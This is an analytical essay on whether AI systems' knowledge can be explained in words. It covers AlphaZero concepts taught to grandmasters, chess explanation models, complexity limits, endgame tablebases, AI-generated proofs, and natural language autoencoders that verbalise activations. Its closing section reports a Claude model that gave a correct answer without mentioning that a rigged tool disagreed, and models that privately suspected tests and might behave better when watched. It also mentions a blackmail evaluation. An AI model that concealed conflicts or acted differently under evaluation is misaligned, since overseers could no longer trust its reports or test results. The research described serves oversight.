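β and γ are the weights on each direction in the best possible copy, and each squared term is the error that remains. For example, suppose the concept is (1, 2), the only human direction is (1, 0) and the only AlphaZero direction is (0, 1). The best human copy is (1, 0), with an error of 2² = 4. The best AlphaZero copy is (0, 2), with an error of 1² = 1, so the novelty is 4 − 1 = 3. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17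 or 18 of every 1,000 original ones.

The filter measures novelty in play, not in language. A concept can pass because grandmasters rarely use it in their games, even if an ordinary sentence could explain it. People might also often play moves that fit a concept they have no name for.

### The grandmasters' test

Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former holders of a world championship title and among the top 0.004 per cent of ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players received the same set.

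The players first solved four puzzles for each concept, which gave a baseline. They then saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a count that seems to include the ones shown twice. A solution was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

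| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The published table lists the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 (44 per cent) better than 7 of 15. Either way, all four players improved, and the one who had found none of AlphaZero's moves improved most.

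### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

In one puzzle, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural choice that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead plays the bishop to g5. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

After White's detour, Black's pawn stands on h6, where it leaves the king more exposed. In AlphaZero's line, the two sides exchange pieces in the centre, and a black knight then moves away, uncovering an attack on White's queen. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. On the usual scale, White has given up nine points for six, but White is still better because Black's king is exposed. Schut and colleagues write that White would be losing if the pawn were still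 on its original square.

The previous two paragraphs describe this plan in plain English, including the purpose of the odd bishop move. It is harder to describe what the plan has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. In one of them, White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and later pushes the pawn in front of the white king to b4, giving it up to open the position. Players usually avoid weakening their own king like this. The grandmaster who studied the puzzle easily explained that the queen move keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4 and supports the later pawn push, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

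Both plans begin with a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice. Schut and colleagues add that the concept seems to involve using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. That description would fit much strong chess, and they acknowledge that the common thread is not immediately clear. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and so may have learned something that the researchers' summary leaves out.

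They also looked for links between this concept and named ones. They found the strongest evidence of links to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and "recapture". The link with space fits both kinds of play, since the plan tends to be available when White has little space and tends to give White more. Such links narrow down what the concept is about but do not define it, much as knowing that a foreign word is related to "kitchen" and "heat" would narrow down its meaning without defining it.

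The researchers roughly describe another concept as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. In their example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and press the attack on the exposed black king. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup its forces on the other side of the board. This manoeuvre is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

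### Concepts the players did not learn

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, scored the same on three and did worse on two. Since only one player studied each concept, the five failures could be due to the concept, the player or the particular puzzles. With four puzzles in the final test, a single oversight changes the score by 25 percentage points. The players had also seen only four worked examples of each concept in limited time, so a failure is weak evidence that a person could never learn the concept.

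The same small numbers also weaken the evidence for the successes. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error indicates how far an average is likely to stray by chance, and this one looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts once, the standard error of those results must be at least 0.3, which makes the gain less than three times the standard error instead of seven times. A gain of that size is still more than chance usually produces. But the evidence is weaker if one ignores the size of the changes and counts only the eight rises and two falls, because ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in nine.

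A larger problem is that no comparison group took both tests without the lesson. The players may have learned only that the answer was likely to be strange, and so looked past their first idea. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players of this strength search for hidden ideas anyway. An experimenter could test this by showing half the players AlphaZero's lines for one concept and the other half equally surprising lines for a different concept, then testing everyone on the first concept. The study had a control of this sort only for its machine pupils.

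Another limitation is that the study counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its choice is usually a good guide, but a grandmaster's different move may be almost as strong. A higher score therefore shows that players chose more like AlphaZero, not necessarily that they played better. Outsiders cannot easily check these points because AlphaZero's code is proprietary and the researchers, who published the puzzles, withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy. They describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

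### Learning a concept without a description

A larger study that confirmed the result would show that people can learn some machine concepts from examples, but not that anyone can describe them, because the method never produces a written description. Schut and colleagues taught with examples partly to avoid needing a shared language, and partly because generated explanations can introduce errors of their own. They also remark that describing a concept in existing words will make it sound like something people already know, so a truly new concept may need a new term.

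The study also doesn't show that words would fail, because nobody gave a second group of grandmasters the best available written description to see whether it helped. Chick sexers also learned from examples for decades, until two psychologists wrote a page of instructions that captured much of the difference between male and female chicks. A chess coach who studied all the puzzles for one of AlphaZero's concepts might be able to write similar instructions, or might find that every summary is either too vague to use or too narrow to fit all the positions.

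The result is evidence against the strong claim that people can never learn machine concepts of this kind. The best players seem able to learn at least some of them, although the way the concepts were selected favoured that outcome. The researchers looked only for concepts that take the form of a single direction in AlphaZero's activations, and they kept only those that a weaker copy of AlphaZero could learn quickly, so the grandmasters never saw any others.

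### Go players after AlphaGo

Many more people have learned from machines in Go, without anyone extracting a concept first. A free program similar to AlphaGo became available in 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis that compared the moves in 300 years of human games with the moves such a program chose. They matched more and more often over that period, with a steep rise after 2017.

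The players also seem to have got better, not just more machine-like. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises research on Go by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of individual moves stayed fairly level until the program's release. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

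According to the same paper, a study of Go players in South Korea by Shin and colleagues had a comparison group, which the chess study lacked. They found that players doing military service, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This is good evidence that the software caused the improvement, though soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

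Copying probably explains part of the gain, since a player can memorise an opening without understanding it, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Another study by Shin and colleagues found that players' moves became both better and more novel, and that the two changes were correlated. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes how amateurs and professionals now use these programs for teaching and for reviewing their games. The programs are still far stronger than people. No human has a Go rating above 3,900, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

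Like the grandmasters, these Go players learned from examples of good play. The statistics on their moves do not show whether they could put what they learned into words. They may well discuss the new ideas in ordinary Go vocabulary, but their moves cannot show how fully those words describe the ideas.

### Putting an engine's moves into words

Other researchers have tried to generate explanations in words directly by combining a strong chess program, or engine, with a language model. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) uses an older engine, Stockfish 8, to score 200,000 positions on named concepts. The researchers used these scores to find the matching directions in the activations of Leela, an open program similar to AlphaZero. For a given move, their system picks out the most important concepts and passes them to a language model, which writes a comment on the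 move.

This grounds the comment in what Leela's activations contain, a grounding the Frogger rationales lacked. But Stockfish's programmers chose the list of concepts. The system searches only for concepts that are both on that list and in Leela, so an idea that exists only in Leela can appear in the comment only under the name of a similar human concept.

Concept names also help little in choosing a move. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* reports a test of how descriptions of strategies affect play. An engine works out a strategy for a puzzle, including answers to the opponent's best replies, and a language model describes it. A player then reads the description and tries the puzzle. At each turn, the researchers explore the opponent's three best replies and continue with the one that the player handles worst. The score is the player's estimated probability of winning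 from the final position. In the main experiment, two OpenAI language models, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, both wrote descriptions and acted as players. The scores below are for o3's descriptions.

| What the player received | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the position | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork" | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| A description written from the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
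| A description written from the engine's strategy | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The engine's strategy as structured data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Best possible play | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Knowing that a puzzle contains a fork, an attack on two pieces at once, does not tell the player where the fork is. The weaker model improved noticeably with descriptions based on concept names, but the researchers found that o3 had added its own moves to these descriptions. Descriptions of the engine's strategy worked far better. They lost some of the data's detail, but a revised version brought o3 up to the same 0.851.

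The researchers repeated the test with 30 university students and puzzles from a children's chess manual. The students averaged 0.437 without help, 0.513 with the language model's descriptions and 0.531 with the manual's solutions. Perfect play would have scored 0.722. When the opponent always made the engine's preferred reply, students scored 0.604 with the model's descriptions and 0.573 with the manual's solutions. The model's descriptions apparently covered the main line well but left students less prepared for other replies. Words can convey a useful part of an engine's strategy. But children's puzzles use ideas that have long had names, so this test does not show whether words can convey something like AlphaZero's detour with the bishop.

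### A chess program that writes its own explanations

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) connected a small language model to Leela without a fixed list of concepts. The system, QUEEN, has extra layers that let the language model use Leela's activations while it writes. The researchers first trained these layers on simple questions, such as which pieces stand on a certain line or what a knight could capture three moves later. They then trained the system to explain positions by having it imitate 15,000 explanations from a larger language model.

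After that, QUEEN learned from its own analysis. It explained a position and proposed three moves, then explained the positions that those moves led to. A second language model merged these texts into a better explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result. The researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to discard bad moves. Over seven rounds of this training, the system's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster on the same scale. A version without access to Leela lost every game even before these rounds began, so QUEEN depended on Leela's activations.

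QUEEN still plays worse than Leela alone. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of expressing the engine's knowledge in language, which they call "verbalization debt". But the added layers may also pass on only part of what the activations contain, and the language model may be too small to use all of it. Most rounds of training narrowed the gap, so at least some of it was not due to a fixed limit of English.

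QUEEN's explanations are also less impressive than its moves. A language model judge gave them 4.45 out of 5 for fluency but only 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player whose explanations QUEEN had first imitated, scored 3.61 for using concepts correctly. Bhaskar and colleagues note that QUEEN's explanations sometimes include patterns that are not on the board, and that merging explanations can pass such errors on to the next round.

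These explanations also don't tell people what Leela was doing. To check that QUEEN was not just copying Leela's move and inventing a reason for it, the researchers tested it on 1,000 positions that each had at least five almost equally good moves. It disagreed with Leela in 53.8 per cent of them. This suggests that QUEEN makes its own choices, in which case its text can at best explain those choices and not Leela's. (It also shows how often two strong players can differ without either making a mistake, which matters for a study that counts only AlphaZero's move as correct.) QUEEN writes its explanation before it states its move, so the text could influence the choice, but the researchers did not alter the text to see whether the move would change.

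According to Bhaskar and colleagues, repeated self-training cannot teach QUEEN to describe patterns it has never seen described. If Leela's activations contained an idea that no player had named, QUEEN might use it to find the right move but explain the move as a fork or an attack on the king.

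## When an accurate description is too long to use

Grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts from a few examples, but other skills may consist of a great many details that no compact idea can summarize. Even if each detail were easy to put into words, the full description might be too long for anyone to remember or apply.

### Measuring the length of a description

Computer scientists measure length in bits, where one bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. The same object can have descriptions of different lengths, so they look for the shortest. The characters "01" repeated a million times fill more than a thousand pages, but a one-line program can print them. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching from one programming language to another changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because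 a program in one language can run in the other if a translator is added to it, and the translator's length does not depend on the object.

No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Finding a short program shows that an object's complexity is low, but failing to find one does not show that it is high. Likewise, researchers who fail to find a short account of a network have not shown that none exists.

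### Counting the rules that fit on a page

Counting proves that most rules have no short description. A rule that approves or refuses a loan based on three yes-or-no facts must give an answer for each of the 2^3 = 8 combinations of those facts, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A three-bit message can take only eight forms, so it can identify at most eight of the 256 rules, whatever code the sender and receiver agree on.

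With 20 facts, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. Listing one rule in full takes 1,048,576 bits, and there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. A page of 1,800 characters at 8 bits each carries 14,400 bits, so there are at most 2^14,400 different pages. Even if every page described a different rule, the share of rules with a description that fits on a page would be

2^14,400 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^−1,034,176,

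or fewer than one in 2^1,000,000. Including texts shorter than a page less than doubles the count. A richer language would not help either, since it can change which rules get the short descriptions but not how many pages there are.

The full list for 20 facts would fill only about 73 pages. But the loan network that Yampolskiy describes uses a hundred facts, and a full list for that many yes-or-no facts would take about 1.3 × 10^30 bits.

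### Learned rules are not random

The counting argument covers all possible rules, and nearly all of them are random lists of answers. Nobody can learn such a rule from examples, because the cases seen so far give no clue to the next one. A rule like "approve if at least 12 of the 20 facts are favourable" can be learned from examples, and it fits on one line.

A network's weights also describe its rule, usually in far less space than a list of every input and its output. The Q*bert network takes in 28,224 grey pixels, which can combine in more ways than any computer could list, yet its 1.7 million parameters, at 32 bits each, would fill about 3,800 pages. A rule that can be shortened this much is far from random, but a player still couldn't use 3,800 pages of numbers.

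An approximate description may be much shorter. Suppose a network follows the 12-of-20 rule except in 2,000 scattered combinations of facts. Listing these exceptions at 20 bits each would take nearly three pages. The one-line rule alone is still right for 99.8 per cent of the combinations, but wrong for every applicant who falls under an exception.

The physicist Matthew Schwartz argues in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022) that the part of a skill a short description leaves out may be the most valuable. His example is networks that recognise top quarks, a kind of unstable particle, from the particles they decay into. The networks do this significantly better than traditional methods. Researchers can extract a few quantities from them that physicists understand, but the whole network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz expects this gap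 to keep growing, but his article is an opinion piece and includes no measurements of how the gap has changed.

### Theorems about the limits of explanation

Some recent papers try to turn the counting argument into a theory of explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some threshold. The paper's "complexity gap theorem" states that any explanation simpler than the model by more than a fixed amount must give a different output from the model for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's shorter program would also produce the model.

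This result is true but weak. A single disagreement among 1,048,576 combinations might never come up in practice, and an explanation with only that flaw would be excellent.

Rao also shows that a short explanation of a random yes-or-no rule will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. With one page and 20 facts, the same method gives a stricter limit. For nearly all rules, no page gets more than about 57 per cent of the cases right, which is little better than tossing a coin. But Rao's claim that the one-quarter limit holds even for explanations almost as long as the full list cannot be correct. An explanation that listed 90 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would be wrong in only about 5 per cent of cases. The proof works for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the length of the list.

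Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take the system's performance into account. They prove that four things cannot go together: a complex task, good performance, an explanation short enough to understand, and complete faithfulness. For an input x and a correct output y, their inequality is

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI assigns to y. The explanation e has |e| characters of at most L bits each. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI or the input.

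The inequality is based on data compression. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities to any desired precision. These probabilities can be used to give likely outputs short codes, so that y takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct y, so their total length cannot be much less than that of the shortest program that produces y. Suppose that program has 100,000 bits and the AI gives y a probability of 1 in 1,024. The code takes 10 bits, so the explanation must have at least 99,990 bits, or about seven pages, if we ignore the constant.

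In this theorem, faithfulness depends only on the system's outputs, so even the printed table of fruit trays would count as completely faithful to the fruit formula. Suzuki and Wang also use shortness in place of interpretability, reasoning that nobody can understand an explanation too long to read, and this is enough to prove impossibility.

The theorem hardly limits explanations of the simpler systems that people have tried to explain. The shortest program for y is never much longer than y, because a program can contain y and print it. Eight bits are enough to identify one of 200 bird species, and five are enough for a joystick action, so the inequality allows explanations of any length for the bird classifier's choices or the Q*bert agent's moves. The theorem matters for systems that produce long texts or images, and it could also matter for a classifier if the explanation had to reproduce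 the network's activations, an extension that Suzuki and Wang allow for.

A long output can have a short explanation. A sequence of a million coin tosses is hard to compress, but "each side comes up half the time" completely describes the best possible predictor. Suzuki and Wang show that unpredictability does not always account for complexity in this way. Nobody can calculate how much of the complexity of human language comes from unpredictability, and Suzuki and Wang admit that their measure is unlikely to be computable in practice. They hypothesize that no short program can write well, since programs wrote poorly until large language models arrived.

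They conclude that researchers should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They leave for later work the question of how long an explanation must be to be, say, 95 per cent faithful. They also do not consider computing time, which is decisive in chess.

### Chess endings without a plan

For chess positions with few pieces, people have a complete and correct account of perfect play. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes how programmers produce it by working backwards from checkmate. They mark every position where one side is checkmated, then every position from which the opponent can give that mate in one move. Next they mark the positions where every move by the defender leads to one of those, and so on. The resulting endgame table gives the result of every position and the number of moves to mate.

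Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* announced a full set of tables for seven pieces. The chess site also released a partial set for eight pieces in *Op1*. The partial set takes up 63 tebibytes, or about 38 billion pages at one byte per character.

Some of the wins in these tables take hundreds of moves. *Eight-piece tablebases* gives records of 243 moves for six pieces and 517 for seven, counting until the winner reaches a simpler won position. Counting to checkmate, the seven-piece record is 549 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. The record had roughly doubled with each extra piece, so people expected about a thousand moves for eight. Marc Bourzutschky has since worked through the eight-piece endings without pawns, and the longest win he found takes 584 moves.

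Experts cannot see a plan in such wins. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a record-length six-piece win and wrote that grandmasters understand its moves no better than beginners do. Strong chess programs can also misjudge these positions. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an engine that rated Black only slightly better in a position that the eight-piece table shows to be a win.

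The 38 billion pages nevertheless have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the rules of chess and the instructions for working backwards would reproduce them all if it ran for long enough. A person could read this exact description of perfect play in an afternoon, but couldn't use it during a game, because carrying it out takes months on large computers.

### Attempts to turn the tables into rules

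Players want something between the table and the program, such as a few principles that produce good moves. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook while a computer defended using a table. Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win, but Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. He then studied the ending, played again and won on the fiftieth move. A strong player could evidently learn this ending, but the table's defence did not follow the patterns players knew.

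Other researchers had computers look for the rules. In the early 1980s, Ross Quinlan's program ID3 produced decision trees for chess endings with a rook against a knight. The trees correctly identified positions that were lost within a few moves, but chess experts could not follow them. Alen Shapiro got more readable results for a rook against a pawn about to become a queen, largely because he first had an expert divide the problem into smaller ones with familiar names. The program then learned a small tree for each.

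People have also extracted useful advice by hand. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books based on five-piece tables. Matej Guid and colleagues published a partly automatic method in 2009 and used it to write instructions for teaching checkmate with a bishop and a knight. The results were poorer for two bishops against a knight. Experts had thought this ending was often a draw until a table showed that it is usually a win, sometimes after more than 60 moves. The endgame specialist John Roycroft studied it at length with the table and only partly mastered it.

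No comparable set of rules is known for the wins that take 500 moves. Such positions hardly ever occur in play, so few people have looked for one, and some of these wins may follow a plan that nobody has noticed.

### Donald Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, compared methods of play by how much they store and how much they calculate. An endgame table stores almost everything and calculates almost nothing, while the short program stores little and calculates an enormous amount. People have limited memory and calculate slowly, so they can use only methods that need modest amounts of storage and calculation. Michie called this range the "human window". Advice such as "drive the king into a corner of the bishop's colour" falls within it.

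Michie's strictest standard, set out in 1988, requires a learning program to teach people what it has learned so that they do better than people who studied only the examples. This is more demanding than asking people whether an explanation is clear. A Frogger rationale that was pleasant to read but taught nothing would have failed this standard.

In 2018, Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested whether people could apply rules that a program had written in logic. Participants could not work out a relation between several things from examples alone, but they applied it correctly after reading the program's definition.

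Learning a rule can also make people worse at a task. In 2021, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a simple two-player game using rules that a program had learned. The rules improved people's play when people could take them in and apply them with less effort than working out the moves themselves. When the rules did not meet these conditions, people did worse than those who had learned without help. An accurate description that is too long can therefore harm performance, which a theorem about description length would not show.

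### A proof that people can check but not survey

Mathematical proofs produced by machines can be too long for people to take in, although they seem a more favourable case for explanation. Their steps are written in a formal language that people designed, so they contain no undefined terms and no cues that people cannot see.

The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that regions sharing a border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, the computer established that if a certain smaller map could be coloured with four colours, the whole map could be too. The smallest map that needs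 five colours therefore cannot contain any of the arrangements, but it must contain one, so no such map exists.

A reader can follow this strategy in a few minutes. Each check is simple too, but there are far too many to hold in mind, and no single insight covers them all. For that reason, many mathematicians were dissatisfied even if they believed the result.

In 1997, Neil Robertson and three colleagues shortened the proof by reducing the list to 633 arrangements. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a program called Coq checked every logical step. Gonthier's version gave people much better grounds for trusting the theorem, but not a simpler reason why four colours are enough.

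### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many, but not all, of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

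The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, citing OpenAI's repository. Human readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

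A successful Lean check establishes that a formal statement follows from its definitions. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means, and that the accompanying paper describes the same proof. In September, OpenAI released a separate solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, but not the one in the paper. If so, someone who studied the paper to understand the checked proof would be studying the wrong argument.

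A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the official problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI's proof establishes. Checking the proof's steps would not answer this objection, because it concerns which statement the model proved.

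Several mathematicians could not follow the October papers at all. One of them reports in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, according to Infobae, whereas Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noted that other authors were better cited in the papers he looked at.

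Poor writing is a separate problem from excessive length, and an editor can improve it. People edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability before OpenAI released it. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted called publication a first step in human understanding. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops on the major results. It is too early to tell how many of the proofs have a short central idea, like the strategy behind the four-colour theorem, and how many will remain long chains of correct steps.

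Mathematicians can rely on a proof without knowing how the model found it, because they can check the proof itself. A loan network or a Q*bert agent produces no separate object like this, so people who want to know whether it will work in new conditions have to study the network. Readers can also check explanations of a formal proof against the proof itself. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to write documents explaining it. Such documents may contain mistakes, but a patient reader can compare each step with the code.

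## Turning a language model's internal states into English

A mathematician who doubts an explanation of a formal proof can read the proof itself, but a language model's activations are only lists of thousands of numbers. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods for turning these lists into words. One produces a few short passages about an activation, and the other lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to use. Unlike the bird and Frogger programs, neither method learns from human explanations of a task.

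### Rebuilding an activation from a text

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built autoencoders whose compressed version is a passage of English. They used two language models, both adapted from the model they wanted to study. The verbaliser receives one activation, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes four or five snippets of text about it. The reconstructor computes an activation from this text alone.

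Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original. If h is the original activation, z the text and R(z) the activation that the reconstructor computes from it, training reduces the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the closer the reconstructor gets. Nobody has to know in advance what an activation means.

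To score an autoencoder, the researchers compare its error with that of a program that ignores the text and always guesses the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error of guessing the average).

If guessing the average leaves an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations leave an error of 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

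This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score rose. They therefore added a preliminary stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This stage alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had learned.

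### What the texts revealed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues converted the activations from one such conversation into English, the resulting texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

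In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this explanation.

The researchers also used the texts to change what the model did. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 usually rhymes it with "rabbit", and the text for the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this text to describe a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model stopped using "rabbit" and tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. The change worked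 only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but even this partial success shows that the text described something that influenced the rhyme.

Developers also want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, since it may behave better if it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the model's internal states at 50 randomly chosen positions in each response into English, and flagged the response if any of the 50 texts indicated awareness of a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

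A text that doesn't mention a suspicion of being tested is weak evidence that the model has none. On an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method detected less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in its own writing. The 50 positions often didn't include the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion, and even texts for positions right next to that passage didn't mention the suspicion.

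In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether such texts can reveal information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. It answered either from the document itself or from verbalisations of four to eight of the activations it produced while reading the document. The model was more accurate with the verbalisations for almost all of the 32 wordings of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone, so difficulty in putting these facts into words does not explain why Qwen3-8B failed to report them.

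The method also brings back the problem of length. Each verbalisation is easy to read, but there would be too many for anyone to read them all. One verbalisation takes up about 500 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. That would cover only one layer of the network.

### False details

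Many of the details in these texts are wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely to recur in the texts for neighbouring positions. They therefore read the texts for recurring themes and confirm anything important by other means.

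The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though false statements should not help the reconstructor. Deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the rate by adding a short final phase in which another language model rewarded statements that matched the source and penalised those that contradicted it. When they used these rewards throughout training, the verbaliser learned to write vaguely.

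Anyone can check a statement about a Korean chronicle against the passage, but there is no such source for checking a statement that the model is planning to deceive its user, which is the kind developers most want to rely on.

### Summarising the prompt

The activation at the end of a passage carries much information about the passage, so a summary of the passage can be enough to rebuild much of the activation. The preliminary stage, which trains the verbaliser only to write summaries, already yields about half the final score. On a classification test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the main training raised the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 texts only from 83 to 86 per cent. They also concede that a language model with access to the whole prompt would probably do well on all of their tests.

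In the extreme case, the verbaliser could copy out the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes saw it quote sentences, but the length limit on its texts prevents it from copying long prompts in full. Bazzani and Mossing found that as training went on, the reconstructions kept improving, but the texts became less informative about the period of a book and about the techniques Qwen3-8B used when it solved mathematics problems without writing out steps. They suggest that the verbaliser may drop information useful to an auditor in favour of information more useful for reconstruction.

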